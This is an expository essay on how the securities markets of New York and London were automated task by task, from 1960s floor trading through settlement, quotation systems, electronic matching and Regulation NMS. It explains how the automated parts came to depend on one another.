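# Piecemeal automation of complex systems: how automating securities markets part by part changed the whole

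## What a securities market does and how it worked by hand

A securities market is a place or network where people buy and sell financial claims, chiefly shares, which are portions of ownership in a company, and bonds, which are tradable debts. An exchange is an organised securities market with members, rules and published prices. In the early 1960s the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), founded in 1792, was by far the most important exchange in the United States, and people did nearly all of its work with telephones, pencils and slips of paper. Over the next half-century, exchanges in New York, London and elsewhere handed that work to computers, one task at a time. The work involved more than was apparent, and it is hard to judge what the computers changed without knowing what people had been doing.

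The best guide to how the market worked by hand is *Exchange Markets* (1963), a chapter of a study of the whole securities business by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates it. SEC staff watched the trading floor and questioned its members for the study, and the chapter traces an order from the customer to the ticker tape. The work falls into six tasks: deciding what to trade, delivering the order, matching it with an opposite one, publishing the price, clearing and settling the trade, and supervising the people who do these things.

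### One purchase, step by step

Say that in 1962 an investor in Cleveland decided to buy 100 shares of a company at about $50 each. She might have relied on the stock tables printed in 526 newspapers, or on her broker's advice, which the SEC warned could be biased if the broker's firm held the stock. Only the Exchange's 1,366 members, each of whom had bought a "seat", could trade on the floor, so she gave her order to an employee of a member firm. She could place a market order, which told the broker to buy at the best price then available, or a limit order, which set the highest price she would pay and might wait for days or never go through.

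The office wired or telephoned the order to the firm's order room in New York, which passed it down a direct line to a clerk at the edge of the trading floor. The clerk wrote the stock's symbol, the number of shares and the terms on a slip of paper, and signalled the firm's floor broker by flashing the broker's number on a large board. The broker collected the slip, or sent a page for it, and walked to the "post" where that stock traded, one of 19 on the floor.

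The specialist at the post was the member who ran trading in that stock and had duties to keep it orderly. The broker asked him for the quote, which was the highest price at which anyone would buy (the bid) and the lowest at which anyone would sell (the offer). Much of the quote came from the order book, the list of standing orders to buy and sell, ranked by price and usually by time. In 1962 this was a physical book, which the SEC (1963) described as a looseleaf binder about 4 inches by 11, with buy orders on the left, sell orders on the right, and a place for every eighth of a dollar.

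The SEC's own example is a stock at 49 bid, 50 offered, with buyers for 1,000 shares at 49. With some invented orders filled in around those figures, the page might have read:

| Bids to buy | Shares | Offers to sell | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $49 | 1,000 | $50 | 200 |
| $48½ | 300 | $50½ | 300 |
| $48 | 700 | $51 | 1,000 |

The gap between the best bid and the best offer, here $1, is the spread. Anyone who bought 100 shares from this book and sold them back a minute later at the same quotes would lose $100 before commissions. Liquidity is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price far, and this book has more of it for sellers than for buyers. A seller of 1,000 shares gets $49 a share. A buyer of 1,000 takes 200 at $50, 300 at $50½ and 500 at $51, pays $50.65 on average, and leaves the best offer a dollar higher than before.

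The books of 103 stocks that the SEC examined in February 1962 varied widely. Among stocks priced at $20 or more, the most active group averaged 45,600 shares on the book within 10 percent of the last closing price, and the least active about 3,600. In active stocks, the spread between the best public buy and sell orders ranged from an eighth of a dollar for General Telephone & Electronics to three-quarters for Texas Gulf Sulphur. In inactive stocks it could reach $3.

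The Cleveland investor's broker could pay 50, or he could bid 49⅛ and hope that a seller would accept, at the risk that the price would rise in the meantime. Most specialists thought a broker who guessed wrong owed his customer the difference. If several brokers bid the same price, the first to speak had priority. If no one was clearly first, priority depended on the size of the bid, and brokers who were still tied flipped a coin.

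Often no seller was there. In the three weeks of 1961 that the SEC studied, half of the daily records for individual stocks showed fewer than 15 transactions, so a buyer and a seller of the same stock would rarely turn up at the same moment. When one side was missing, the specialist could trade for himself. He might offer 100 of his own shares at 49½, which gave the buyer a better price and halved the spread. A trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference, is a market maker. In 1961 specialists dealt for their own account in 29.3 percent of the NYSE's volume in standard 100-share lots and handled roughly another 30 percent as brokers for other people. Keith Funston, the Exchange's president, told Congress that year that the essence of the specialist's job was dealing for his own account.

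But suppose the specialist had a customer's order to sell at 50 and matched the investor with that customer. The broker and the specialist noted the names of the firms on each side, but nobody signed anything.

Another chain of people published the price. An Exchange employee at the post wrote the sale on a slip, and a page sent the slip in a plastic container through a pneumatic tube to the ticker room. Typists there keyed it onto a tape that ran over telegraph wires to 3,795 ticker machines in 700 cities. This normally took several minutes. The tickers could print at most 500 characters a minute, so when trading was heavy the Exchange dropped the first digits of prices, then the volumes. During the market break of May 1962 the tape ran as much as four hours late, and people far from the floor could see little but old prices and occasional "flash" prices for 30 stocks.

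After the trade was agreed, the investor still had to receive her shares. Clearing is working out who owes what after a trade, and settlement is exchanging the securities for the money. The two firms compared records later the same day and had four days to pay and deliver, which the industry extended to five early in 1968, according to Time's *Wall Street Speeding It Up* (1968). Shares were delivered as paper certificates. *Certificates and Computers* (Wells, 2000) describes how the seller's signed certificate went to the company's transfer agent, usually a large bank, which recorded the new owner and issued a new certificate in her name. Customers who traded often left their shares with the broker in the firm's own name, known as a "street name", which avoided some of this paperwork. Brokers kept one set of books for cash and another for securities, and the second had to balance stock by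 stock, since 100 shares of Ford could not make up for 100 missing shares of General Motors.

According to Wells, a purchase or sale took up to 68 steps. DTC (1999), the Depository Trust Company's published history of itself, says certificates passed through as many as 100 pairs of hands. The company's business was replacing this system, so its count may be too high. Still, the system handled the 3 million shares a day that the NYSE traded in 1960. When a broker could not get the certificate in time, the trade became a "fail", and somebody had to follow it up.

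### What else the specialist did

Matching was the visible part of the specialist's job. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) draws together several decades of sociologists' fieldwork on trading floors and finds two other functions, which it calls sensemaking and norm enforcement.

Sensemaking is the interpretation of other traders' orders and behavior. A broker who meets an offer of 10,000 shares has to wonder whether the seller knows something bad about the company, and if every buyer wonders that, nobody trades. Economists call this problem adverse selection. An intermediary can ease the suspicion by hinting at what sort of seller it is without revealing the seller's identity. People on the floor also interpreted each other directly. In the futures pits that Caitlin Zaloom studied, traders responded differently to an order in a frightened voice than to one in a confident voice.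 The New York specialist had less freedom to share information than the general account suggests, because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbade him to reveal orders in his book that other members could not see. He could tell a broker the one price at which a large block would sell, but not how many shares were on order at each eighth of a dollar.

Wayne Baker found that market makers enforced norms by refusing to trade with colleagues who sold into a falling market. Mitchel Abolafia, who studied the NYSE itself, found that specialists who met their obligations got the new listings, and that people on the floor knew the rulebook and cited it almost reverently. Social pressure could also serve the specialist's convenience. In a letter to the Exchange quoted by the SEC (1963), a floor broker wrote that a specialist would "certainly feel different toward you and your order" if you tried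 to work his stock without him.

Some evidence suggests that the public got something in return. In those three weeks of 1961, specialists tended to buy on days when a stock fell and sell on days when it rose, which steadies prices. "Floor traders", members who traded only for themselves, tended to do the reverse. But the Standard & Poor's 500 index moved less than a point and a half in each of the three weeks, so these figures are poor evidence of what specialists did when prices moved sharply.

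### Abuse and supervision

Only the specialist saw the whole book, and he traded against the people whose orders were in it. One institution had an order with him to buy at 104. The specialist needed shares himself, so he bid 104⅛ and bought 500. The rules allowed this. The SEC pointed out that a market maker needs this power, because a specialist who could never outbid his customers could not narrow a spread or keep prices continuous. But an abusive use of it could look identical on the tape to a useful one.

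A worse case involved Erie Railroad on March 9, 1960. The stock had closed the night before at 9⅝, and before the opening the specialist held matched market orders to buy 1,100 shares and to sell 1,100. He opened it at 8¾, down 9 percent. His book contained a stop order, which a customer had placed as protection against a fall, to sell 1,200 shares if the price dropped to 8¾. The low opening triggered the order, and the specialist bought the shares. He opened the stock low because he was afraid that he might otherwise have to buy both those shares and another customer's at once, when he already held 2,000.

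Stopping this was mostly the Exchange's job, under the system known as self-regulation. Congress had given the SEC final authority in 1934, but the SEC worked through the exchanges, and according to Wells the NYSE alone had substantially more staff and money than the SEC. A specialist needed a floor official's approval before a trade two points away from the last one, or one point if the stock had last sold below $20. These officials, called governors, were members of the Exchange. In the Erie case a governor approved the opening and later said he had misunderstood the facts. The Exchange's vice chairman told the specialist that he had shown "extremely poor judgment", but nobody made him adjust the price. Any one of 14 governors might handle a minor irregularity without the Exchange's staff, and the SEC (1963) objected that one specialist would be investigating his fellow specialists.

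The opening of IBM stock on May 29, 1962 shows how much depended on these people. The stock had lost 37½ points the day before, and that morning sell orders exceeded buy orders by about 7,000 shares. The governor at the post, Edwin Stern, already owned the stock and was uneasy about buying more. He got two colleagues' approval to open it 30 points down if he had to, and kept working on the opening. The wider market turned upward, and IBM opened at 1:47 in the afternoon, up 4½. The SEC thought the delay must have affected the whole market but saw no way to measure by how much. The Exchange's later inquiry into the specialists' conduct did not analyse the opening.

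In its summary that August, the SEC (1963) reported no widespread abuses among NYSE specialists, but said discipline had been weaker than circumstances warranted. Its staff had found "manifold and prolonged abuses" on the smaller American Stock Exchange, which also used specialists. Conduct had differed this much between people doing much the same job a few streets apart, which counts against describing floor traders in general as either responsible or corrupt.

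### What the market was for

The Cleveland investor's $5,000 went to the previous owner of the shares, and the company got none of it. People usually name raising capital for companies as the first job of a securities market, and companies do that by selling new shares. The market's second job is to let owners sell their shares. This helps companies raise capital because buyers pay more readily for something they know they can resell.

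The third is setting prices that reflect what a company is likely to earn, so that investors and managers can tell good uses of money from bad. Prices also mattered away from the trading floor, because a bank that had lent against shares might demand more collateral after a single low sale. The fourth is spreading risk. The median company on the NYSE had about 8,000 shareholders, so its failure need not ruin any of them.

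These jobs can conflict. Funston wrote in 1962 that the "sole purpose" of a modern marketplace was a dependable mechanism for buying and selling, ideally at a price close to the last sale. The Economist's *The rise of the financial machines* describes the job of capital markets as processing information so that savings flow to the best projects and firms. If bad news has just cut a company's worth by a fifth, a specialist who lowers the price in small steps serves Funston's purpose but for a while publishes the wrong price. People could already argue about which job was the market's purpose, and who gets to decide, before computers were involved.

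### Piecemeal automation and whole-system change

Piecemeal automation means handing an institution's tasks to machines one at a time, each for its own reason, without a design for the whole. The sociologist Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra spent years looking for a coherent political project behind the automation of British and American stock markets. In *Automating Finance*, he describes finding many fragmented projects instead, some begun by technical staff well below the leadership.

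Whole-system change is a change in how an institution behaves, who runs it or what it serves that cannot be seen by looking at one part alone. The specialist's job shows how automating one part might lead to such a change. He matched orders, interpreted events and kept colleagues in line from the same spot on the floor, partly using the same book. A machine that takes over the matching may do it faster and with less cheating, and anyone who checks only the matching will see an improvement. But the interpreting and policing would then have to move elsewhere or stop, even though nobody had decided that they should.

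Did a long series of sensible local decisions change what the securities market as a whole does, who runs it and whom it serves? If so, what were the steps, and would the same thing happen to other institutions that automate this way?

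## How each part was automated for its own reasons

### Settlement

Settlement failed first, so it was the first task Wall Street handed to computers on a large scale. In 1965 a study for the NYSE forecast that turnover would reach 10 million shares a day by 1975. According to Wells, turnover averaged that much in 1967 and over 12 million in 1968. The trading floor coped fairly well, but the brokers' back offices, where clerks kept the books and moved the certificates, could not keep up. By December 1968 the Exchange's members had $4.12 billion of fails, or overdue deliveries. From June to the end of that year, every American stock market closed on Wednesdays so the clerks could catch up.

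Brokers had put off buying computers because a mainframe could cost $1 million and their business had always swung between boom and bust. A firm could lay off clerks in a slump, but it had to keep paying for a machine. When brokers did buy, they rushed, and many made things worse. Some stopped keeping manual records as soon as the computer started, and a few dismissed the senior clerks who understood the old books, so any fault in the new system left gaps in the records that nobody could fill. McDonnell & Co. spent $3 million on a system that did not work and had 4,500 errors in its customers' accounts by late 1968. At Goodbody & Co., the Exchange's fourth-largest member, accountants found about $7.5 million of liabilities in 1970 that a computer fault had hidden. By the end of that year, nearly a sixth of the country's brokerage firms had gone out of business. Botched computerization explains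 only some of these failures, and Wells also blames thin capital and a fall in trading after 1968.

Brokers could use computers to balance their books, but they still had to deliver paper certificates to one another. The NYSE had been working on this problem since 1964, when it organised the Central Certificate Service. The service would hold brokers' certificates in one place, registered in its own name. When one broker sold to another, the service would change two entries in its accounts and leave the certificate where it was. According to DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, the Exchange stopped developing its central accounting programs in 1967 and moved the staff and money to this narrower project. Some brokers wanted instead to keep using certificates but print them on punch cards.

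Wells dates the service's opening to February 1969, while an account published by CSFME, a research centre on securities markets, dates the first settlements to July 1968. The earlier date may refer to a trial and the later one to the full opening. In March 1969 faults forced the service to stop taking new deposits, and it did not fully resume until August. Legal change was also slow, because most states required a paper certificate as evidence of ownership, and each had to change its rules. The Depository Trust Company took over the work in 1973.

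Automating settlement also created a new need for trust, because the depository could work only if customers left their shares with their brokers. But brokers were failing, and if frightened customers asked for their certificates back, the paperwork the service was meant to remove would return. Wells gives this as one reason the industry dropped its opposition to federal insurance. In December 1970 Congress created the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which covered up to $50,000 of a customer's securities at a failed broker and was backed by a $1 billion Treasury credit line. The same law gave the SEC clear authority over how much capital brokers must hold, though the people who set out in 1964 to stop moving paper had sought neither this authority nor the insurance.

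### Prices

Shares not listed on an exchange traded "over the counter", among dealers who quoted prices by telephone, so a broker who wanted the best price had to call several of them. SEC officials disliked the wide spreads in this market and found it hard to supervise. The fullest account of their thinking is *Impersonal efficiency and the dangers of a fully automated securities exchange*, a 2011 Foresight review that Beunza, Millo, Pardo-Guerra and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote for the British government. According to the review, the SEC wanted quotes on computers partly because a computer keeps a record that an inspector can check later.

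The National Association of Securities Dealers, which regulated these dealers, had its quotation system, Nasdaq, running by 1971. Nasdaq linked hundreds of market makers to a pair of Univac mainframes in Trumbull, Connecticut, so that a broker could see their quotes side by side. As Castelle explains in a 2017 dissertation on the computing behind exchanges, the system was a central store of dealers' quotations. It did not carry out trades, so the broker still had to make the deal.

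Exchange members welcomed the automatic reporting of trades in 1966 because the only floor jobs it threatened were the typists'. In 1972 the SEC proposed that every exchange file a plan for publishing its trades. The NYSE and the American Stock Exchange responded with a plan for one combined system, to be run by a computing company they jointly owned. This system became the consolidated tape, which began in 1975 and put trades from all the exchanges on one record.

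A tape shows only completed trades. In January 1978 the SEC also required exchanges and dealers to publish their current quotes, so a computer could work out the national best bid and offer. If the NYSE offered a stock at 50⅛ and the Pacific exchange offered it at 50, the national best offer was 50. A customer who paid 50⅛ in New York could now see that he had paid too much, but his broker had no quick way to reach the better price. That same month, the SEC called for a system to carry orders between exchanges.

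### Order delivery

The NYSE had meanwhile been automating the delivery of orders to its own floor, where a broker walked to the post for 100 shares much as he did for 10,000. In 1976 it started the Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT), which sent small orders straight from a member firm's office to the specialist. Those trades no longer needed a clerk, a page or a floor broker, but the specialist still executed them.

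The Intermarket Trading System, which linked the exchanges in April 1978, also left the specialist in place. The idea came out of secret meetings in 1975 between officials of the Pacific exchange, who wanted access to New York's customers, and NYSE officials, who were under SEC pressure to join a national system. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, a message went over a slow telephone line to a teletype machine on the other exchange's floor, and somebody took the paper to a specialist. Bill Lupien of the Pacific exchange later said there was "no question we could have done it automated", but that the NYSE did not want to. Using the system was voluntary at the NYSE until 1981, and after that NYSE specialists ignored it even when they may have had a duty to use it.

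The NYSE's members owned the Exchange, so they could decide which tasks it automated. Its chairman, William Batten, said in 1980 that its technology was "designed to respect the crucial importance of human judgment" in executing trades. Batten had an interest in saying this, but nothing suggests that he was insincere, and the work specialists did besides matching orders, described in section 1, gives his claim some support.

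The Exchange kept automating the work around the specialist. SuperDOT, introduced in 1984, carried orders of up to 2,000 shares. Staff began moving the paper order books onto screens, starting with the book for the airline Pan Am, and finished the whole floor within 18 months of the crash of October 1987, when volume had been too high for the paper books to handle. Between 1982 and 1995 the Exchange spent more than $1 billion on screens, telephones and hand-held terminals. The economist Larry Harris recalled that after all this the specialists "still had to basically press the button". Orders that had once arrived at walking pace now reached the specialists almost at once and in far greater numbers, and the specialists were the slowest part of the system.

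### Matching

The people who automated matching mostly worked outside the NYSE, for customers it served badly. Pension funds and mutual funds traded in blocks of 10,000 shares or more, and if word of a big order got around the floor, the price moved before the order was complete. By the early 1970s, Instinet let institutions trade blocks with each other anonymously through a Univac computer in Watertown, Massachusetts. Castelle traces the system to a fairly accidental connection. The brokerage Weeden & Co., which backed Instinet, had also invested in Keydata, a Watertown firm that rented out computer time.

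Weeden persuaded the Cincinnati Stock Exchange, which was struggling to stay open in 1974, to display competing bids electronically, according to the SEC Historical Society. The Pacific exchange went further and executed orders by computer. A small exchange had little to lose by automating the work that specialists did in New York.

The NYSE opened a fully electronic market for corporate bonds in 1977. Gorham (2011), in a history of screen trading, calls it the first anywhere "as best we can tell", though Instinet could also be considered the first if a broker's private system counts. The same year, the Toronto Stock Exchange introduced its Computer-Assisted Trading System (CATS), which matched orders for shares. So the NYSE's managers knew that a computer could match orders, and ran one that did, for about three decades before they let computers do most of the work of trading shares.

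The London Stock Exchange (LSE) ran the trading floor, settled the trades and policed its own members, and it had no large rival at home. In the 1970s, merchant banks angry at its fixed commissions set up ARIEL, an electronic system modelled on Instinet. ARIEL never attracted much trading, but the threat brought commissions down for large investors. In 1978 the Office of Fair Trading ruled that the LSE's rulebook broke competition law. The dispute ended in the 1986 reforms known as Big Bang, when the LSE abolished fixed commissions, admitted foreign members and let firms act as both broker and market maker.

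It also introduced SEAQ, a network of screens on which market makers posted quotes. SEAQ's designers meant it to reproduce the trading floor, and dealers still negotiated by telephone. In 1989 the LSE added an automatic system for small orders, but even this let brokers send orders to market makers they already dealt with. According to the Foresight review, some people in the market preferred it to rival systems for that reason.

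In 1995 a group of technologists who had left the LSE opened Tradepoint, an exchange with an electronic order book that investors could access directly. Some of them had sketched an all-electronic exchange as early as 1980, when the trading floor was still busy. In 1997 the LSE introduced its own order book, SETS, partly because of Tradepoint and partly because regulators thought London was falling behind other financial centres.

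In the United States the push came from a scandal among Nasdaq's dealers. Stocks were still priced in eighths of a dollar, and in 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers in many stocks almost never quoted the odd eighths. If every dealer quotes only prices like 20, 20¼ and 20½, the spread is at least a quarter. The finding suggested collusion, and the SEC investigated.

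In September 1996 the SEC adopted the Order Handling Rules. Suppose a Nasdaq dealer was bidding 20 and offering 20¼, and a customer asked him to sell at 20⅛. Before the rules, the dealer could keep showing 20¼. Now he had to show 20⅛ or pass the order to somebody who would. A second rule added to the public quotes the better prices that dealers had been offering on private electronic networks.

The 1996 rules targeted the dealers, but they also let the networks post their orders beside the dealers' quotes on Nasdaq's screens. A network that matched orders by computer could now compete for any Nasdaq customer. Private trading systems already had 13 percent of Nasdaq's share volume and 1.4 percent of the NYSE's in the SEC's January 1994 survey. Castelle writes that the rules changed the industry "overnight" and left it unclear what separated a network from an exchange.

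The SEC answered that question in 1998 with Regulation ATS, which allowed a network to register either as an exchange or as a broker. SEC releases cited by Castelle show that the display rule came two years earlier, although the Foresight review treats it as part of Regulation ATS and dates both to 1996. The order matters for the argument about planning because the SEC opened Nasdaq to the networks before deciding how to classify them.

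### The trading firms

Investors and brokers also had their own reasons to automate. According to an early-1980s account carried by CSFME, virtually all the major brokers had computerised order entry, and many had connected those systems to the clearing system. Firms did not always automate both the calculation of trades and the sending of orders. In 1987 the leading firm in portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling by formula when prices fell, calculated its trades on a computer and then telephoned a broker.

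Programs that slice large orders addressed the problem that had sent institutions to Instinet. In section 1's example, a buyer who took 1,000 shares from the book at once paid $50.65 on average, because only 200 were on offer at $50. A slicing program would buy those 200, wait for new sellers at $50, and buy again. If sellers kept arriving at that price, the buyer would save $650. If the price rose while the program waited, or other traders noticed its pattern of buying, the buyer might save nothing.

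London's figures are consistent with traders splitting orders into smaller trades, though splitting cannot explain all of the change. The average trade on the LSE's order book fell from £58,508 in 1998 to £21,472 in 2004, while the number of trades rose from 3.6 million to 40.8 million. The total value traded roughly quadrupled, so most of the increase in the number of trades came from trades being smaller. The order book was new in 1998, and some of the change may reflect smaller investors starting to use it.

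A quoting program does the market maker's job. It posts a bid and an offer, lowers both after buying, raises both after selling, and cancels them when prices move on another market. It needs an exchange that accepts and cancels orders electronically, so it had little use on a floor where a specialist handled each order. Timber Hill and Optiver, which now trade at high speed, connected to the electronic exchange Tradepoint in 1995, the year it opened.

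Slicing also took work away from the specialist. An investor with a large order had needed someone to find a trader to take the other side and to hint at who was selling. Once the order is split into 50 small pieces, a computer can match each piece without anyone having to explain the order.

This table gives the main dates.

| Year | Task | What changed | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
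| 1969 | Settlement | Central Certificate Service opens fully | Handled certificates held outside it |
| Early 1970s | Matching | Instinet matches institutions' blocks | Nearly all other matching |
| 1971 | Prices | Nasdaq shows dealers' quotes | Made the trades |
| 1975 | Prices | Consolidated tape | Executed the trades it reported |
| 1976 | Delivery | DOT carries small NYSE orders | Specialist executed them |
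| 1977 | Matching | Toronto's CATS; NYSE bond system | Matched shares in New York and London |
| 1978 | Prices, delivery | National best bid and offer; Intermarket Trading System | Specialist executed linked orders |
| 1986 | Prices | London's SEAQ | Negotiated by telephone |
| 1995–97 | Matching | Tradepoint, then SETS | Dealt in shares outside the order books |
| 1996–98 | Matching | Order Handling Rules, then Regulation ATS | NYSE specialists still executed orders |

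By about 2000 the NYSE floor was the large exception to automation. The networks complained that they could not program their systems to wait while a person in New York considered an order. In *Why Some Dealers and Exchanges Have Been Slow to Automate*, Peterffy and Battan (2004) blamed market rules that made it hard for specialists and other market makers to make money honestly once prices moved in cents. They argued that some had improperly exploited the time and place advantages of a manual floor. Peterffy ran an electronic trading business and had written the paper for an SEC hearing, so he was not neutral. But in October 2003, according to the Foresight review, the Exchange fined five of its seven specialist firms $150 million for abuses that included trading ahead of their customers.

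The Exchange's chairman, Richard Grasso, had just resigned over a pay package of $139 million. In 2004 the job went to John Thain, president of Goldman Sachs and a longtime supporter of electronic trading. That year the SEC also proposed new rules, Regulation NMS, that would favour fast markets over slow ones. The dispute over Grasso's pay helped to close a trading floor, and similarly unlikely causes recur throughout this history.

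### Fischer Black's design for the whole

Before most of this happened, the economist Fischer Black described a completely automated market in a 1971 article, "Toward a Fully Automated Stock Exchange". Black had worked on computer systems for libraries and hospitals, and later became famous for a formula for pricing options. He proposed connecting everyone in the market to a network and replacing the NYSE's specialists with a central computer. His argument covered brokers, exchanges and over-the-counter dealers together. He thought computers could do their work far more cheaply, without making prices less stable or treating small investors unfairly.

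Black also said that in a good market, people should always be able to trade small amounts at close to the current price. They should be able to trade large amounts near that price too, if they spread the trading over a long period. The slicing programs later spread out large trades in this way, which leaves little for a specialist to do.

Black started from what he saw as the market's purpose and asked which people it needed, whereas the exchanges' managers started from a job that was going wrong. An obvious objection to his plan is that it treated the market as a system for setting prices and so left out the specialist's work of interpreting orders and enforcing norms. But his design was published, so anyone could have raised that objection. When the NYSE installed DOT, there was no comparable document to object to.

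The markets of 2004 had many parts of Black's design but combined them differently, with trading split among several competing computers and one large floor. Black himself had proposed a new design by then. In *Equilibrium Exchanges* (Black, 1995), traders would give up ordinary market and limit orders and instead state how urgently they wanted to trade, with more urgent orders moving the price further. Dealers would lose money in such a market, so it would have no specialists. Real exchanges kept the ordinary orders, and trading firms found that they could make good profits as dealers.

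### Did anyone plan it?

Pardo-Guerra writes that financial automation "was not entirely planned or designed, it just sort of happened". That could mean that nobody planned even the parts, that people planned the parts but not the whole, or that somebody planned the whole and got a different result. The evidence supports some of these readings more than others.

People planned the individual parts. The NYSE spent about five years on the certificate service before it opened properly, and supporters had to get the law changed state by state. DOT, SEAQ and Tradepoint all had designers who knew what they wanted. Pardo-Guerra's account is consistent with this, since the fragmented projects he describes were also planned.

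The best candidate for a plan of the whole is the Securities Acts Amendments of 1975, in which Congress directed the SEC to set up a national market system. The SEC had already called for a central market in 1971. That same year, *The Securities Markets* (Martin, 1971), a report for the NYSE's governors by the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had sections on a central market system, communication technology and the end of the certificate. According to a 1973 Senate report, all versions of the idea included a communication system that would let every order for a security meet every other and would report every trade.

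Congress was vague about how to build the national market system. Mendelson and Peake (1979), in *The ABCs of Trading on a National Market System*, sorted the proposals into those that would keep the existing exchanges and connect them electronically, and those that would replace the exchanges' floors with a single nationwide market on computer screens. *Networked Markets and Mainframe Politics in Wall Street's First Digital Age, 1968–75*, a conference paper based on the archives of the NYSE and the SEC, finds that a political disagreement lay behind these proposals. Some people wanted exchanges to compete with little interference, and others wanted the government to help write the rules of a single computerized market.

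Congress had given the SEC a goal that both sides could accept. The SEC pressed the NYSE but would not dictate the technology, so the exchanges built the version that cost them least. By 1978 the United States had a common tape and a national best price, but orders in different markets still could not all trade against each other. The NYSE kept most of the trading in its stocks. Congress had wanted competition among markets, but the NYSE faced little of it for over 20 years.

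The Foresight review offers a different explanation. It argues that regulators and technologists shared a belief, which it calls impersonal efficiency, that automated trading was inherently better than trading through people and that intermediaries deserved distrust. A shared belief could push many separate projects in the same direction without anyone coordinating them. There is good evidence that some people held it, including Black and Tradepoint's founders. Goldman Sachs put Black on a team developing electronic trading in the mid-1980s, and according to the review, one of the team's leaders, Duncan Niederauer, later ran the NYSE.

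It is harder to show that the belief drove the history as a whole. The review likens the SEC's central market of 1971 to Black's proposal, but the SEC passage it quotes describes competing dealers who would keep each other honest, whereas Black wanted to do without dealers. SEC officials writing in 1992 sounded more bewildered than committed, and complained of the "almost stupefying rapidity" of technical changes. The NYSE spent its $1 billion on technology that kept the specialist in charge, and London's first screens left traders dealing by telephone. Castelle adds that the people who built the early trading systems used little of the economic theory one might expect.

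The review, which Pardo-Guerra co-wrote, claims that automation had one core driver. That is difficult to reconcile with his later book, which denies that a single paradigm came to govern the field. The book is more convincing about the period before about 1990, when the most powerful exchanges automated to keep their people. Impersonal efficiency explains more in the 1990s, when technologists had working systems to show regulators, who had lost patience with dealers.

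People planned the automation of each part without carrying out a plan for the whole. Some American regulation, above all the 1975 law and the 1996 rules, can be described as a plan that went astray, but that description doesn't fit the history in general, and it fits London less well. The result did not surprise everybody, since Black in 1971 and the LSE's engineers in 1980 had imagined something quite like it and wanted it. They had no authority to order it, and the people who did were mostly trying to fix smaller problems.

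## How the automated parts came to depend on one another

When the ticker tape fell hours behind in May 1962, brokers on the NYSE floor kept trading because they could walk to the post and ask for the price. By 2010, a firm could lose money on a quote it had posted if the quote was a tenth of a second out of date, and many firms' systems shut down automatically if prices moved unusually far.

Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part quickly forces a change in another. The market was less tightly coupled when people did the work, because a person stood between most tasks and could wait, ask a question or ignore a message. The projects described in section 2 removed many of these people, and one machine's output became another's input.

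### What joins the parts

Prices are the most widely shared input. Each American exchange sends its quotes to a central processor, which works out the national best bid and offer and sends the result to everyone. Brokers use that figure to check that a customer got a fair price, and private trading venues use it to price their own trades. Faster firms buy data directly from each exchange and work out the best price themselves, slightly sooner. The Foresight review points out that a lag of a few milliseconds can make the official figure meaningless. According to the software firm Nanex, the quotation system stamped each quote with the time it sent the quote out rather than the time the exchange produced it, so a late quote could look current.

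Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing, or something equivalent, where it is expensive. It links the prices of securities that trade in different cities under different rules. A future on the Standard & Poor's 500 index trades in Chicago, and the shares in the index trade in and around New York. If a large sale pushes down the price of the future, arbitrage programs buy the future and sell the shares, which pushes down share prices in New York too.

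Automated trading can also link the prices of more loosely related stocks. Donald MacKenzie described an example in the London Review of Books in 2011, based on a former trader's account. A rise in the oil price helped ExxonMobil, hurt Delta, and hardly affected Southwest Airlines, which had hedged its fuel costs. The relative changes in ExxonMobil's and Delta's share prices therefore added up to roughly the relative change in Southwest's. When they didn't, programs bet that the relationship would return. As a result, a large sale of Delta shares could move ExxonMobil's share price.

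Slicing programs often respond to trading volume. A program set to 10 percent sells 1,000 shares after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands. It counts shares that other programs pass back and forth the same as shares that investors trade, so it sells faster when those programs trade more.

Traces of this appear in trading records from 2007 and 2008. The economists Joel Hasbrouck and Gideon Saar found that activity ran about 300 times above normal in the first millisecond after someone placed, cancelled or executed an order, too soon for a human response, since a person needs about 140 milliseconds to react even to a sudden sound. They also found peaks of activity 10 to 30 milliseconds after the start of each second, which MacKenzie, in the London Review of Books, attributes to slicing programs that divide the day into equal intervals.

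Many investors also share tools. Funds often use a broker's programs to split and route their orders, so one fault can affect many funds. Joe Gawronski of the broker Rosenblatt Securities complained that people "hit the send button without really knowing where things are going". Karim Taleb of the firm Robust Methods feared that traders had copied the same ideas onto many computers and lost the diversity of human opinion. The Foresight review takes both remarks from trade-press interviews. They are informed opinions, and neither man measured how similar the programs were.

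### Regulation NMS

Firms built most of these connections because they were profitable, but the SEC made one compulsory. In 2005 it voted three to two to adopt Regulation NMS (National Market System), whose order-protection rule bars a market from executing an order at a worse price than the best one displayed on another market. If a stock is offered at $50.01 on Nasdaq, the NYSE cannot fill a customer's buy order at $50.03. It must match the better price or send the order to Nasdaq.

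Specialists found this rule much harder to ignore than the Intermarket Trading System, but the rule protected only quotes that an incoming order could trade against immediately, without waiting for a person. If a quote depended on a specialist's attention, other markets could ignore it and trade at a worse price.

Larry Harris, the SEC's chief economist at the time, made the main argument for treating people and machines alike. A specialist with 30 seconds to respond to an order to buy at $50 can wait to see how the price moves elsewhere. If it rises to $50.05, he declines to sell. If it falls to $49.95, he sells at $50 and buys the shares back for less. Harris called this a free "look back option", and he persuaded the SEC not to exempt the NYSE from the speed requirement.

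Beunza and Millo, who studied the NYSE's floor before and after the change, conclude that the Exchange automated because the law required it to. The SEC still permitted an exchange run by people, but it allowed everyone else to disregard that exchange's prices. Because the NYSE depended on having the best price, this had nearly the same effect as a ban, and the Exchange could not stay as it was.

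The rule also changed what a broker does with a large order. Say the broker wants to buy 1,000 shares, and the NYSE offers 100 at $50.00, Nasdaq 300 at $50.01 and a third exchange 600 at $50.02. The broker's router, a program that chooses where to send orders, splits the purchase three ways and pays $50.015 a share on average. But the three orders travel different distances and can arrive at different times. A trading firm that sells the first 100 shares may guess that more buying is coming and cancel its offers on the other exchanges before the rest of the order arrives. The customer then pays more, although every exchange has followed the rule.

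### The NYSE goes from floor to hybrid

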